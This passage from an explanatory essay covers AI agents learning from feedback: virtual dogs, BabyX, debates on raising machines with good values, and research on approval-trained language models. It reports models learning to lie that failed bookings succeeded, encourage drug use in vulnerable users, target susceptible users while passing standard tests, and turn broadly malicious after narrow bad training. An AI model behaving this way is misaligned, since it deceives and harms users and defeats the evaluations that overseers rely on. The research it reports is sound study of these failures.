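They started mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small text model from Meta that had already gone through safety training. Other language models played the users and supplied the thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers retrained the model on these ratings after each batch of conversations and used the updated version for the next batch. There were about 128,000 opening situations of four kinds:

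- In therapy-style conversations, users wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs or stealing, and approved when the model supported them. It learned to encourage them.
- In booking conversations, the model tried to buy a ticket with a tool that always failed, and users tended to disapprove when it admitted this. It learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.
- In conversations about a risky choice, users were undecided, and could give better ratings later if they had made the harmful choice and enjoyed it. The model learned to leave out the dangers.
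- In political conversations, the model learned to agree strongly with whatever the user believed, however extreme.

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. Every simulated user in these experiments was susceptible to bad behaviour, which is plausible when users cannot see that a booking has failed, but not in therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore reran the therapy conversations with a mix of users. Those whose descriptions implied that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot rewarded harmful support, while those whose descriptions implied independence rewarded good advice.

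Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to give them harmful encouragement while treating the rest appropriately. In one comparison, the same model gave opposite advice to two users who had almost identical problems and differed only in their described character. The model could tell the groups apart from other differences in their backgrounds, even when it was not told outright that a user was gullible.

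Even a small group of susceptible users can change how a model learns to reply to them. Suppose the initial model gives a harmful reply 1% of the time. Susceptible users approve of the harmful reply in 90% of cases and of a careful reply in 30%, while other users approve in 10% and 80%. If the model cannot distinguish the groups, the majority's disapproval reduces the harmful reply almost to zero for everyone. If it can, the formula applies to each group separately. With b at 0.1, susceptible users then get the harmful reply about 80% of the time, and other users about once in 100,000 replies. This result does not depend on the size of the susceptible group, although a very small group would supply fewer examples to learn from.

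Common tests for sycophancy and toxicity failed to catch these models. Their scores often barely changed, and the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored the same as the original. Tests made up of general questions will miss harmful behaviour that depends on who is asking.

The attempted remedies worked only partly. Mixing in ordinary safety training data improved the models' test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, even when it made up 75% of the data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations before training often helped. In the booking conversations, this stopped the model from lying about the ticket, but the model learned instead to talk users out of travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

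The researchers chose to include users who would reward harmful replies, so the experiment cannot show how common such users are among people who use real companions. They found, without building it into the experiment, that a safety-trained model would come across those replies by chance and reserve them for the users who liked them. Similar harmful behaviour also appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which was more than three times the size of the Llama model. All of these models are small and old by the standards of 2026.

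The experiment did not involve real people, for reasons of cost and ethics. Williams and colleagues point to a study from the same year by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led models to convince human judges that wrong answers were right. That study supports the general mechanism with real people, but it tested questions about facts and computer code, not effects on vulnerable users.

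Meta's later account of its characters also limits how far the result applies to them. The experiment used user approval as the only reward, while Meta got its main reward from paid annotators and considered reinforcement learning on user signals an unsolved research problem. Williams and colleagues expect annotators to be harder to exploit individually, because a model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge it. They make an exception for annotators who chat with the model directly, because the conversation reveals something about them. Meta used both kinds of annotation. It also selected some training examples by how likely users were to continue the conversation, which a dependent user may be very likely to do.

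### Memories and context

A companion's behaviour towards a user can also change without any training, because the software keeps notes from earlier conversations, and these notes can create a feedback loop. Suppose a woman complains that her colleagues dislike her. The companion responds with sympathy, and the software saves a note that her colleagues treat her badly. A month later she mentions that they went to lunch without her. The note makes the model more likely to treat the lunch as further proof, when it might otherwise have suggested that they forgot to invite her or that she ask to join them next time. The software may then save the lunch as another example of bad treatment. Her own account of her colleagues comes back to her as if it were established fact. Replika lets users delete such notes, but she would have to notice the note and want it gone.

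The experiment with susceptible users gives some idea of how much a short note might change a model's behaviour. The two users got opposite advice from the same model, with the same weights, and only the description of their character differed. A companion product could store such a description as a memory. Williams and colleagues suggest that people might unintentionally train a model to behave harmfully only towards their own profile. But the model in the experiment had learned during training to respond to such cues, so a memory might have much less effect on a model without that training.

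There is little evidence from released products. In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it had seen cases where a user's stored memories made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that memory broadly increased it. OpenAI gave no numbers, and the product was a chatbot without an avatar.

### Grok in July 2025

An agent's context can also come from strangers. Grok replies in text to people's posts on the social network X. In July 2025 it praised Hitler, made generalisations about people with Jewish surnames and spread other antisemitic tropes. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update on 7 July had accidentally restored some old instructions, which changed how Grok interpreted users' posts. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot.

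One of Grok's instructions was to "reflect the tone and context of the post", according to Dataconomy (2025). If a post was hateful, the obvious way to follow that instruction was to be hateful in return. The Hill's *Grok issues apology after antisemitic posts controversy* quotes xAI as saying that the old code had made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, had earlier called the bot "too compliant to user prompts".

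On this account, the instructions led Grok to match whatever it was answering, and it would stop once xAI removed them. It had not lastingly learned antisemitism from X. The case is closer to Tay's repeat command than to training on conversations, although Grok wrote its own replies instead of repeating a user's exact words.

xAI also said that the fault was independent of the underlying language model, which is harder to accept. Whether an instruction to match the tone of a post produces praise for Hitler depends partly on the model's weights. Before xAI published its explanation, Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, judged that Grok's training had probably played a part, along with the material it gathered. She also reported that xAI had changed its published instructions over the 4 July weekend so that Grok would not avoid "politically incorrect" claims.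 Giving the old instructions to several models would show how much of the fault lay in the instructions and how much in Grok.

Grok wrote its antisemitic posts in public, where thousands of people could see them and complain, and xAI shut it down within a day. A companion that mirrored its user's hatred would do so in a private conversation, where only the user would see the reply and might well rate it positively.

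## How have researchers built agents that learn like children?

Few of the people who taught Tay, SimSimi or a companion app were trying to bring up an agent well, but researchers have also built agents for teachers who know they are teaching. The main examples here are a virtual dog and a virtual baby, which learned from praise, scolding and other people's reactions, somewhat as pets and small children do. They picked up tricks, words and emotional associations, but nobody has shown that either acquired a moral value.

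### Turing's child machine

The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed building a machine that learns like a child in his 1950 essay *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He thought writing a program for an adult mind would be enormously laborious, so he suggested writing one for a child's mind and then educating it. He compared a child's brain to a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank pages. He did not expect the first attempt to succeed. An experimenter would have to build a child machine, teach it, see how well it learned, and then try another design. Turing likened this process to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection.

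Turing defined a punishment signal as one that makes the machine less likely to repeat whatever came just before it, and a reward signal as one that makes the machine more likely to repeat it. He added that neither definition depends on the machine having feelings.

Turing also thought that reward and punishment could only be part of the teaching, because they carry so little information. He gave the example of a child who has to discover the text of the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, and gets a blow for each wrong guess. If a text has 200 words, and each could be any of 1,000, the child needs about ten yes-or-no answers to identify each word, since halving 1,000 possibilities ten times leaves about one. The whole text takes about 2,000 answers, and if half of them are "no", the child receives about 1,000 blows. Turing concluded that the teacher also needs "unemotional" channels of communication,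 such as a language for giving orders.

Turing said he had taught one such machine a few things, but that his methods were too unorthodox for the attempt to count as a real success. He also expected that the teacher would often have little idea what was going on inside the machine, even if the teacher could predict some of its behaviour.

### Teaching a virtual dog to sit

In online virtual worlds such as Second Life, people move about as animated figures. In September 2007 Novamente, a software company led by Ben Goertzel, announced that it would bring learning animals to these worlds. Its partner was the Electric Sheep Company, which made add-ons for virtual worlds.

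*Virtual pets that can learn* (2010), a blog's republication of a March 2008 report, describes a demonstration in which a man tells a dog to sit and the dog does nothing. He repeats the command and it lies down, so he says "No!" Then he sits down himself and tells the dog to try it. The dog sits, and he says "Good!"

The owner first had to type a message such as "I am going to teach you to sit", which started a lesson called "sit". The dog then watched the owner's figure and copied parts of what it did. In Second Life the software received the three-dimensional coordinates of everything nearby and could recognise legs by their geometry, which made copying easier than it would be for a robot that must find a person's legs in a camera image. Goertzel programmed the software to map the movements of human legs to the dog's own. The dog then tried variations and settled on those that earned the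 most praise, because its programmers had made earning praise one of its goals.

*An Integrative Methodology for Teaching Embodied Non-Linguistic Agents, Applied to Virtual Animals* (Goertzel, Pennachin and colleagues, 2008) describes a teaching method called imitative-reinforcement-corrective learning. Each part of the name refers to a different signal from the teacher. The software searched for a procedure, a sequence of movements that would produce the desired behaviour. It used the teacher's examples to estimate how good a candidate procedure was, then received the teacher's own judgement as praise or scolding. The teacher could also correct the virtual dog's behaviour as it was acting.

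The software could use hill climbing to find better procedures, making a small change and keeping it if the result improves. It could instead use a form of simulated evolution, which works with many candidates and builds new ones from the more successful.

A rough calculation shows why the examples matter. Suppose fetching a stick takes four movements in the right order and the dog can make ten different movements, so there are 10,000 possible sequences. If the owner can only say "good dog" or "bad dog" after each complete attempt, and the dog tries sequences at random without repeating any, it will need about 5,000 attempts on average, or about 14 hours at ten seconds each. If a demonstration settles three of the four movements, only ten sequences remain, and the dog can try them all in under two minutes. Turing made the same point about "Casabianca", that praise can confirm a good guess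 but the teacher needs some other way to show the learner what to guess.

### Lessons nobody intended

The dog could also learn without being taught. According to Digital Trends, the pets' built-in goals included finding food, getting exercise, seeking new experiences, avoiding danger, and receiving rewards and love. The software recorded what happened to the pet and searched the record for combinations of events and actions that tended to come before a goal was met. Goertzel gave the example of a dog that learns to touch its bowl when a person enters the room because this makes food more likely. He called this a rudimentary form of communication by gesture.

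With the same method, the pet would also learn less endearing patterns. If an owner laughed and said "good dog" whenever the pet knocked over a visitor's drink, it would have as much reason to repeat that as to repeat a trick. Its goal was the owner's approval, and the software had no separate way to measure whether the owner was right to approve.

### Why Goertzel wanted a crowd of teachers

Goertzel chose virtual worlds mainly because they had so many people who could teach his agents. In an interview for UgoTrade's *Artificial General Intelligence in Second Life* (2007), he said he hoped to harness what he called the wisdom of crowds by releasing virtual pets or babies, which would learn human knowledge from users just by playing with them. Giving software a virtual body was also much cheaper than building a robot, and a virtual world allows a wider range of activities than most games.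 He suggested that people might pay tuition to send a virtual baby to school.

More than eight years before Tay, Goertzel planned to give each pet its own "brain" but pool knowledge from all of them on Novamente's servers, so that once one dog had mastered a trick, others would find it easier. A good teacher might need to teach fetch only once, but a bad teacher's lessons would also spread to other people's pets, much as players' sentences could spread to other players through the chat engine behind Boyfriend Maker.

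In *Virtual pets that can learn*, Deb Roy, an AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said he liked the ideas but feared people would tire of training their pets. He also asked what results showed that Goertzel's team was doing better than others who had tried something similar. If Roy was right about boredom, the people most willing to keep teaching would have had an outsized influence on the pooled knowledge, whatever their reasons.

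### What Novamente demonstrated

Goertzel said he had taught his virtual dogs to play fetch, kick and dribble a football, fake a shot and perform a simple dance. There was a video demonstration, but the list of tricks comes from Goertzel, who was both the teacher and the head of the company. This is reasonable evidence that a skilled teacher who knew the software could train the dogs to do a few things, but it doesn't show how well an ordinary user would have managed.

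The company had announced much more than this. In 2007, Goertzel claimed to have a "fully functioning animal brain". HowStuffWorks reported that he expected virtual dogs and monkeys to go on sale that October, followed by parrots that could learn to speak and eventually human babies that would grow up in the virtual world. The dogs had still not come out by 31 March 2008, and The Kurzweil Library's *Virtual pets can learn just like babies* (2008) put their release later that year. It is unclear whether they ever reached the public, and no results are known from the crowd of teachers Goertzel wanted.

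*A pragmatic path toward endowing virtually-embodied AIs with human-level linguistic capability* (2008) describes agents that were learning simple tricks and communicative acts, and presents human-level conversation as a possible result of the work.

A later version of the dog could understand and produce some simple English, though it had not learned most of this from its owners. *A General Intelligence Oriented Architecture for Embodied Natural Language Processing*, by Goertzel, Pennachin and colleagues, describes this dog, which lived mainly in another virtual world, Multiverse. If someone told it that they could see a tree and a ball and then said "Grab it", the dog would choose the ball, because it could not grab a tree. It could also answer a question about what was next to the tree. It built its sentences partly by matching ones it had met before, but hand-written rules converted between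 words and meanings. If the rules failed to put an answer into words, the dog replied that it knew the answer but didn't know how to say it. The team regarded these rules as a stopgap that a more powerful system would have to replace with learning.

Stephen Grand, who created the artificial-life game *Creatures* in the 1990s, doubted much more could come from this kind of upbringing. He liked Novamente's approach but thought a Second Life character received too little sensory information to become very intelligent. He compared it to painting a picture while looking through a drinking straw.

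In 2008, Selmer Bringsjord, Andrew Shilliday and colleagues at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute were also developing a virtual character with a child's abilities, but they were engineering those abilities directly instead of having the character learn them. The character, Eddie, could reason about what other people know and believe. Rensselaer's *Bringing Second Life To Life* (2008) credited Eddie with a child's reasoning abilities.

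Later researchers working on virtual dogs paid more attention to the teacher. Around 2016, researchers at Washington State University had people with no programming experience train a virtual dog by rewarding good behaviour and punishing mistakes. The dog moved slowly when it was uncertain, which showed users that it needed clearer guidance, and sped up as feedback made it more confident. Tay's users had no comparable sign of what the bot had understood or whether they were teaching it anything.

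### BabyX

BabyX is a simulation of an 18-month-old child with a realistic face and body. Mark Sagar, who had worked on facial animation for films at Weta Digital, developed it with a group at the University of Auckland and then at his company, Soul Machines. According to fxguide's *Avatars and Agents*, he based its appearance on scans of his daughter. The group wanted to test theories of how a child's brain works, and to use parts of BabyX's model, such as those for eye movements and emotion, in the company's Digital People.

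BabyX sees the user through a camera and hears them through a microphone. The user can also stroke its upper arm through the interface. It can handle objects in its own simulated environment. Software models of various brain regions process this input and activate simulated muscles in the face, so its expressions are not scripted.

Six emotional circuits form the base of the model: approach or interest, joy, fear, anger, distress and startle. Each circuit produces certain behaviour in response to certain stimuli. For example, a human voice with the right timbre and rise and fall in pitch triggers the approach circuit, and BabyX lowers its eyelids and smiles. These responses are built in, much like the rules that make the Level 2 Digital Person look worried when a user is angry.

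The circuits also release simulated chemicals, and the program tracks eight concentrations. Approach releases dopamine and oxytocin, and joy releases dopamine. Fear and anger both release norepinephrine and cortisol. Cortisol speeds up BabyX's heart and breathing, oxytocin slows them down, and norepinephrine makes its movements more sudden and jerky. An emotion can therefore still affect BabyX's behaviour after the event that caused it is over. Emotional behaviours also inhibit one another, so as anger gradually builds, BabyX can switch abruptly from frightened to angry behaviour.

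More complex emotions combine one of these states with something else BabyX is doing. The developers model sulking as anger plus a tendency to hold back from acting, and confusion as distress plus low confidence in a judgement, such as a prediction of what will happen next.

### How BabyX learns

BabyX also learns actions through dopamine, which makes it more likely to repeat whatever led to the dopamine's release. Sagar's team demonstrated this with *Pong*, an early video game in which the player moves a bat to hit a ball. They connected BabyX's simulated motor neurons to the bat and showed it the game. At first BabyX moved the bat aimlessly, as a baby waves its arms. When the bat happened to hit the ball, the model released dopamine, which strengthened the link between the ball's path and the movement BabyX had just made. After enough hits, BabyX began to move the bat to where the ball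 was going. It had no teacher in this case, because the game supplied the reward.

BabyX can also learn words. When shown a picture of a sheep, it smiles and says "sheep". It can associate objects and events with emotions, so something initially neutral can later please or upset it. Its memory stores events in order and gives more weight to those that were surprising or strongly emotional.

Suppose BabyX is reaching for a virtual cup, and a caregiver says "Stop that!" in a cross voice. The software recognises a cross voice by its loudness and timbre, so it would not treat the same words spoken gently as cross. The cross voice discourages BabyX from whatever it is doing. The developers do not specify whether the voice also sets off the fear circuit. If it does, the model releases norepinephrine and cortisol, BabyX's heart and breathing speed up, and its movements become jerkier. The fearful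 behaviour also competes with the reaching, and if the fearful behaviour prevails, BabyX stops reaching.

The episode can affect what BabyX does later. BabyX may associate the cup with an unpleasant emotion, and an upsetting event is more likely to stay in its memory. It uses stored sequences to predict what will come next. If it had reached for the cup four times and heard a cross voice after three of them, a simple count would give a 75% chance of hearing one after the next reach. BabyX chooses actions that it predicts will turn out well, so it should become more likely to leave the cup alone.

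The caregiver's reason for objecting doesn't affect what BabyX learns. The cup might have been hot or might have belonged to another child, or the caregiver might just have been in a bad mood, but BabyX would hear the same voice each time.

Most of the evidence for what BabyX learned comes from the people who built it. Even fxguide is not fully independent, because one of its writers, Mike Seymour, co-wrote an article about BabyX with Sagar. The *Pong* demonstration makes it credible that BabyX could learn an action from rewards, but there are no figures for how quickly or reliably it did so.

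As of 2021, only BabyX's developers and the participants in supervised child-development experiments were using it, partly because Soul Machines worried about what might happen if people mistreated it. The developers considered BabyX's simulated brain far less complex than that of a rat or mouse.

### Nine ways to tutor a machine

Novamente's dog and BabyX both relied on a few methods of teaching. *Raising AI* (Bieger, Thórisson and Garrett, 2014) describes nine ways a tutor can help a system learn, based on how people and animals teach their young. It distinguishes a system's realised intelligence, which is what it can do now, from its potential intelligence, which is the most it could achieve in its lifetime. The paper defines raising a system as helping it realise as much of that potential as possible, as quickly as possible.

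| Method | What the tutor does | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Heuristic rewarding | Rewards useful steps as well as final success | The learner may chase the extra rewards and neglect the goal |
| Decomposition | Teaches the parts of a task separately | The parts may not fit together again |
| Simplification | Starts with an easy version and makes it harder | The easy version may teach the wrong thing |
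| Situation selection | Chooses situations that the learner gets wrong | The tutor must find out which ones they are |
| Teleoperation | Takes control of the learner's movements | The learner must be able to repeat them alone |
| Demonstration | Performs the task | The learner must translate the actions to its own body |
| Coaching | Gives instructions during the task | Tutor and learner need a shared language |
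| Explanation | Describes in advance what to do or how to approach it | The learner needs language, memory and prior knowledge |
| Cooperation | Does the task together with the learner | It overlaps with simplification and demonstration |

Novamente's lessons combined demonstration, reward and correction. A cross voice stops BabyX, which is a simple form of punishment because BabyX responds to the tone and does not need to understand the words. Learning from explanations is much harder for an agent, but parents often explain to children why they should not do something.

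Bieger and colleagues tried seven of the nine methods, all except explanation and cooperation, on a program that learned to cross a grid, solve a small sliding puzzle, or do both in turn. It used Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning. The program keeps a table with a value Q(s, a) for each action a in each situation s, and adjusts this value after each move:

new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + 0.05 × (r + 0.75 × best Q(s′) − Q(s, a))

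Here r is the reward the agent just received, and best Q(s′) is the highest value of any action in the new situation s′. The 0.05 sets how quickly the values change, and the 0.75 makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones. All values start at zero, and reaching the goal earns a reward of 100.

The first time the program reaches the goal, only the value of its final move changes, from 0 to 5. The value of the move before it doesn't change until the program makes that move again, and then it rises only to about 0.19. The values therefore spread backwards from the goal very slowly. Opposite corners of a 15-by-15 grid are 28 moves apart without diagonal moves, and even when the program has learned the route perfectly, the first move has a value of only 100 × 0.75²⁷, or about 0.04. The tutor can help by deducting a point for every bad move, which gives the program useful feedback long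 before it finds the goal.

In Bieger and colleagues' examples, all seven methods reduced the number of steps the program needed to learn a task perfectly. They say that this was not an experimental study and that the methods will not always help. Sometimes a program does better by itself. A human tutor is also slow. A program that makes 1,000 moves a second can make a million in about 17 minutes. If a tutor reduces this to 10,000 moves but takes a second to judge each one, training will last nearly three hours. They therefore suggest that specialised AI systems could do some of the teaching. An agent taught by other software might have very little contact with the people whose standards it is supposed to learn.

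Their warning about extra rewards matters most for an agent that learns from praise. If a chess program earns points for capturing pieces, it may pass up a guaranteed win to capture more. Similarly, a child-like agent that earns praise whenever it says sorry may learn to do more things that call for an apology.

### Tricks, preferences and moral values

A teacher can easily check whether an agent has crossed a grid or fetched a stick. Checking whether it has learned a moral value is harder, because the value has to apply in situations the teacher never arranged. Suppose an owner scolds a virtual dog each time it takes a neighbour's ball, and the dog stops. It might have learned to leave other people's things alone, or only to avoid that ball, to avoid that neighbour, or not to take the ball while the dog's owner is watching. All of these would produce the same good behaviour during training.

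To tell them apart, someone would have to leave a stranger's hat within the dog's reach while its owner was away. One such test would not be enough, because a dog that left the hat alone might only be wary of unfamiliar objects. The known demonstrations of Novamente's dogs and BabyX included no such tests, so they give little support to the argument that a good upbringing will give a machine good values.

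BabyX comes closest to acquiring something like a value. It can link an object to an emotion and then express that link in a sentence such as "I like dogs". If it had learned to like dogs from a caregiver's reactions, that would be a simple case of absorbing a value. But it could like dogs without having learned that hurting them is wrong.

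## Can a good upbringing give a machine good values?

Some researchers believe that a machine could acquire good values much as children do, from people who treat it well, set a good example and correct its mistakes. They argue first that written rules have failed. Critics reply that much of a child's moral learning depends on the child's brain, so a machine with a different kind of mind could learn nothing good even from loving teachers. Both sides developed their main arguments before large language models existed, and the results of recent experiments on those models don't fit either side's expectations very well.

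### Why not just write rules?

The science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov imagined robots that obey a short list of laws, the best known of which forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. Bugaj and Goertzel (2007), in *Five Ethical Imperatives and their Implications for Human-AGI Interaction*, tried to turn "I will not harm humans" into something a machine could use. Goertzel is the researcher behind Novamente's virtual dogs, and Stephan Vladimir Bugaj was his colleague there.

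The maxim needs additions. The machine has to know what to do when one person attacks another, which side to take when both are fighting, and whether it may hurt a few people to save many. A tyrant could use the resulting rule, because people who commit genocide usually claim to be protecting humanity from some group. Forbidding the machine to side with whoever strikes first does not fully solve the problem, because the first to strike is sometimes forestalling an attack that the enemy has announced. Bugaj and Goertzel conclude that ethical judgement depends so heavily on context that nobody can separate it from the rest of an agent's thinking.

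In *Chasing the Mirage of “Ethical” AI*, the computer scientist De Kai gives three reasons for a similar conclusion. The first is that principles conflict. If a runaway vehicle will hit five people unless the AI steers it into one other person, Asimov's law seems to forbid both choices, and ranking the laws by importance doesn't help when a law conflicts with itself. The second is that AI systems mostly act by communicating, and it is much harder to tell whether a remark or an omission harms somebody than whether a collision does. The third is that machine-learning systems adapt to the culture around them, so nobody can hardwire ethics into them.

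The point about communication matters most for conversational agents. Microsoft's rule that Zo should avoid religion also made it refuse friendly mentions of the Quran. The claim about hardwiring goes too far, since companies do put fixed filters around models that learn. These filters can block a topic fairly reliably but are bad at telling a cruel joke from an affectionate one.

De Kai also asks how machines can do the right thing when people disagree about what it is. He cites the Moral Machine, an online game from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that has collected over 100 million decisions about dilemmas like the runaway vehicle. Players from different cultures tended to make slightly different choices. Such disagreement is as much a problem for upbringing as for rules, because families that disagree about whether to let the vehicle run on will presumably teach their agents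 different choices.

### The five imperatives

Bugaj and Goertzel propose that an agent balance five aims instead of following rules. They want people to follow the same aims when dealing with machines. They object to Asimov's laws partly because a law requiring robots to obey humans would make robots slaves.

- **Imitability.** Act in such a way that you would be glad if others copied you in a comparable situation. This is their version of the Golden Rule.
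- **Comprehensibility.** Act so that others can understand the principles behind what you do.
- **Experiential groundedness.** Don't expect an agent to follow a principle unless it has met many examples of that principle, in its own life or by watching others.
- **The categorical imperative.** Act on principles that you would be happy to see as universal laws. They take this from the philosopher Immanuel Kant.
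- **Logical coherence.** Hold principles that fit together.

These aims can conflict. If parents acted only on principles that a two-year-old understands, they would neglect the child. The Golden Rule also fails if someone applies it too literally. Parents don't want their toddler to change nappies for them, but they should still change the toddler's. They can justify this by the more general principle that people should look after the helpless, including the parents themselves in old age.

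In this theory, groundedness makes upbringing necessary. An agent that faces a new case looks for similar old ones, so it needs a large stock of examples, and it can collect far more of them by watching others than by acting alone. Bugaj and Goertzel derive three requirements for teaching from this. Teachers must visibly follow their own principles in a variety of situations. What they teach must matter in the learner's own life. The learner must also practise, both by imagining other people's points of view and by making real moral choices that its teachers then praise or criticise.

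By the same reasoning, Bugaj and Goertzel name the copying of antisocial human companions as one of the most likely sources of misbehaviour in early machines that learn by imitation. Besides violence, a machine could pick up greed, cliquishness or hypocrisy from teachers who preach one thing and do another. They gave this warning nine years before Tay, but the forum anecdote about a chatbot that one vitriolic user turned against Asians fits it better than the tweets that users dictated to Tay.

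This is sensible guidance for teachers, but it includes no method for weighing the five aims, and Bugaj and Goertzel accept that thoughtful agents will weigh them differently. It would therefore be hard to distinguish an agent that had learned badly from one that had reached an unusual but defensible view. They support the theory with human education and general ideas about learning, but with no experiment in which a machine acquired a moral principle.

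Five years later, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) set a more modest goal in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*. They think it unlikely that any method can guarantee that an advanced machine will be friendly to people, and aim only to improve the odds. One of their nine methods is ethical teaching suited to the machine's stage of development.

### Is everyone a parent?

In *From Social Interaction to Ethical AI* (2018), Matthias Rolf, Nigel Crook and Jochen Steil suggested the more modest goal of teaching robots what people find socially acceptable, leaving aside dilemmas on which humans cannot agree. Robots would learn this from social rewards, such as approval, though the researchers thought that plain reinforcement learning would not be enough. This goal has the advantage that a robot can observe whether people accept its behaviour. But groups differ in what they accept, so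 a robot that learned from the regulars of an abusive forum could meet the standard while behaving abusively.

De Kai's book *Raising AI* (2025), which shares its title with Bieger and colleagues' earlier paper on tutoring, makes everyone responsible for AI's upbringing. De Kai calls his readers "parental guardians and role models" for systems that mimic and amplify human behaviour, and tells them to remember that they are the training data. In the Team Human episode *De Kai*, he argued that how people behave in front of AI systems matters more than what people tell them.

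A 2026 review, *raising ai by lowering expectations*, accepts the comparison with children but likens the engineers who train a model to parents, and users to the community that the child moves through. Children copy classmates and neighbours as well as parents, but a parent also controls a child's early surroundings and shapes its values before it goes out into the world. Users can do neither for a model.

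The review is right that a typical user has little influence. If a million people each rate ten replies, one conscientious person supplies a millionth of the ratings. De Kai's advice makes more sense for a companion's memory, where one user may supply nearly everything in it.

### What children bring with them

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), a writer and theorist on the dangers of AI, argues in *Detached Lever Fallacy* that upbringing works on children because of what is already in their brains. He took his title from a television plot he had heard about. A ship's captain removes a control lever from an alien vessel and takes it to his own ship, which then gains the alien vessel's powers. In reality, the lever would do nothing without the machinery it controlled. In his analogy, praise and scolding are the lever and the child's brain is the machinery. People notice how upbringing differs between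 families but overlook the machinery, because practically every child has it.

His main comparison is with an animal that grows a thick coat only in cold weather. It needs more complicated genes than an animal whose coat is always thick, because it must also detect the cold and respond by growing more hair. A careless observer would attribute the thick coat to the weather alone. Similarly, a child who responds to kindness by becoming kind must have something in its brain that produces this response.

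Children also do more than copy adults. When the adults around them speak a mixture of incomplete languages, children develop a creole, a full language with a grammar that the adults' speech lacked. People who were abused as children are more likely than others to abuse their own children, but many don't.

According to Yudkowsky, a machine will respond to its upbringing in these ways only if its makers design it to. He thinks it would be easier to build a machine that is kind however people treat it than one that becomes kind if they raise it well. And a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible will keep that goal even if loving parents raise it.

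This argument is convincing for agents whose goals are fixed, such as Novamente's praise-seeking dogs. A kind owner could change which tricks earned praise, but not the dogs' goal of earning it.

The comparison with fur is weaker, because a general ability can be simpler than a specific one. A program that multiplies any two numbers is shorter than one that multiplies all of them except 6 and 13. Similarly, a program that absorbs whatever people say can be very simple, as Cleverbot does this by storing their sentences. It will pick up cruel remarks from one visitor as easily as kind remarks from another. A child with good parents can usually ignore some of what the neighbours say, but a simple copier lacks that selectiveness.

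The two sides disagree most clearly about rebellion. Bugaj and Goertzel warn that people who impose rigid limits on a learning machine may create the equivalent of a malicious teenager who turns on oppressive parents. Yudkowsky replies that such resentment evolved in human tribes, and questions whether programmers would write it into a machine line by line.

### Where the argument can fail

The case for upbringing depends on four claims:

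1. Good conduct depends too much on context for anyone to write it down as rules.
2. An agent must therefore learn it from examples and correction, in a world that it shares with people.
3. A machine will draw roughly the same lessons from good examples and correction as a child would.
4. The people who teach the machine will mostly set a good example.

If all four are true, a good upbringing will probably give a machine good values.

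De Kai says that nobody can hardwire ethics into machine learning any more than into human children. He assumes that a machine would learn what a child learns. Yudkowsky disputes that assumption, though he can accept that ethics is too complicated for a list of rules.

Bugaj and Goertzel think a machine must be built in a way that lets it learn from its upbringing. They say that human brains have a built-in tendency to imitate, and they intend to give their machines one too. If a machine might become superintelligent too quickly to be taught, they want programmers to code empathy and ethics into it beforehand. Goertzel and Pitt's first method, ahead of teaching, is to engineer the ability to acquire ethical knowledge. So both sides agree that the learner needs some built-in machinery. They disagree about whether imitation, reward and correction are nearly enough, at least for a machine of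 about human intelligence, or leave most of the work undone.

Almost nobody in this debate assumes that machines will have good teachers. Bugaj and Goertzel expect some people to teach machines badly, and De Kai wrote his book because he thinks people already do.

### What a language model starts with

A newer reply to Yudkowsky is that today's models do not start empty. A language model has learned from a huge amount of human writing, including advice columns, novels, court judgments and arguments about right and wrong. This writing is full of people returning kindness for kindness, so the model's makers did not need to write that disposition line by line. When someone corrects the model, the correction may draw on what it has already learned, somewhat as a scolding draws on what is already in a child.

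The experiments by Williams and colleagues, described earlier, are a useful test of this reply. Their model gave harmful encouragement only to the simulated users who rewarded it, so it could evidently still give good advice, but training on approval had taught it to withhold that advice from those users. Moral knowledge of this kind makes good behaviour possible but does not ensure it.

Human writing also includes many liars, bullies and murderers. If a lesson can draw on the decent people in that writing, it might equally well draw on the bad ones.

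### How a narrow lesson spreads

In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained language models to write computer code with security holes without telling the user about them. The models then also began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect the researchers called emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the user wanted for educational purposes. Insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause the effect, and it apparently also mattered what sort of assistant would supply such code in that situation.

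In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment at OpenAI, using bad advice. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Each question had a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They trained each copy of GPT-4o on one set of answers, then tested it with 44 questions designed to bring out malicious or unethical replies.

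The copies trained on wrong answers misbehaved well outside their field. When someone asked a model trained on bad car maintenance advice for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misbehavior than obviously wrong ones. The models trained on correct answers did not start misbehaving in this way.

Rewards alone can also make a model misaligned. Wang and colleagues gave o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, higher scores for inaccurate answers, and it became more broadly misaligned as training went on. A score carries little information, as Turing thought, and contains no description of a villain. But the model may not have needed one if it had already learned from human writing what villains are like.

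The model's written reasoning supports this explanation. After the bad training, it sometimes described itself as having a "bad boy" persona, or as AntiGPT. Wang and colleagues also used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separated GPT-4o's internal activity into 2.1 million patterns. They looked for patterns that had become more active after the bad training, then tested the effect of strengthening or weakening them. They called the pattern with the greatest effect the "toxic persona". Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and weakening it in the badly trained copies suppressed them.

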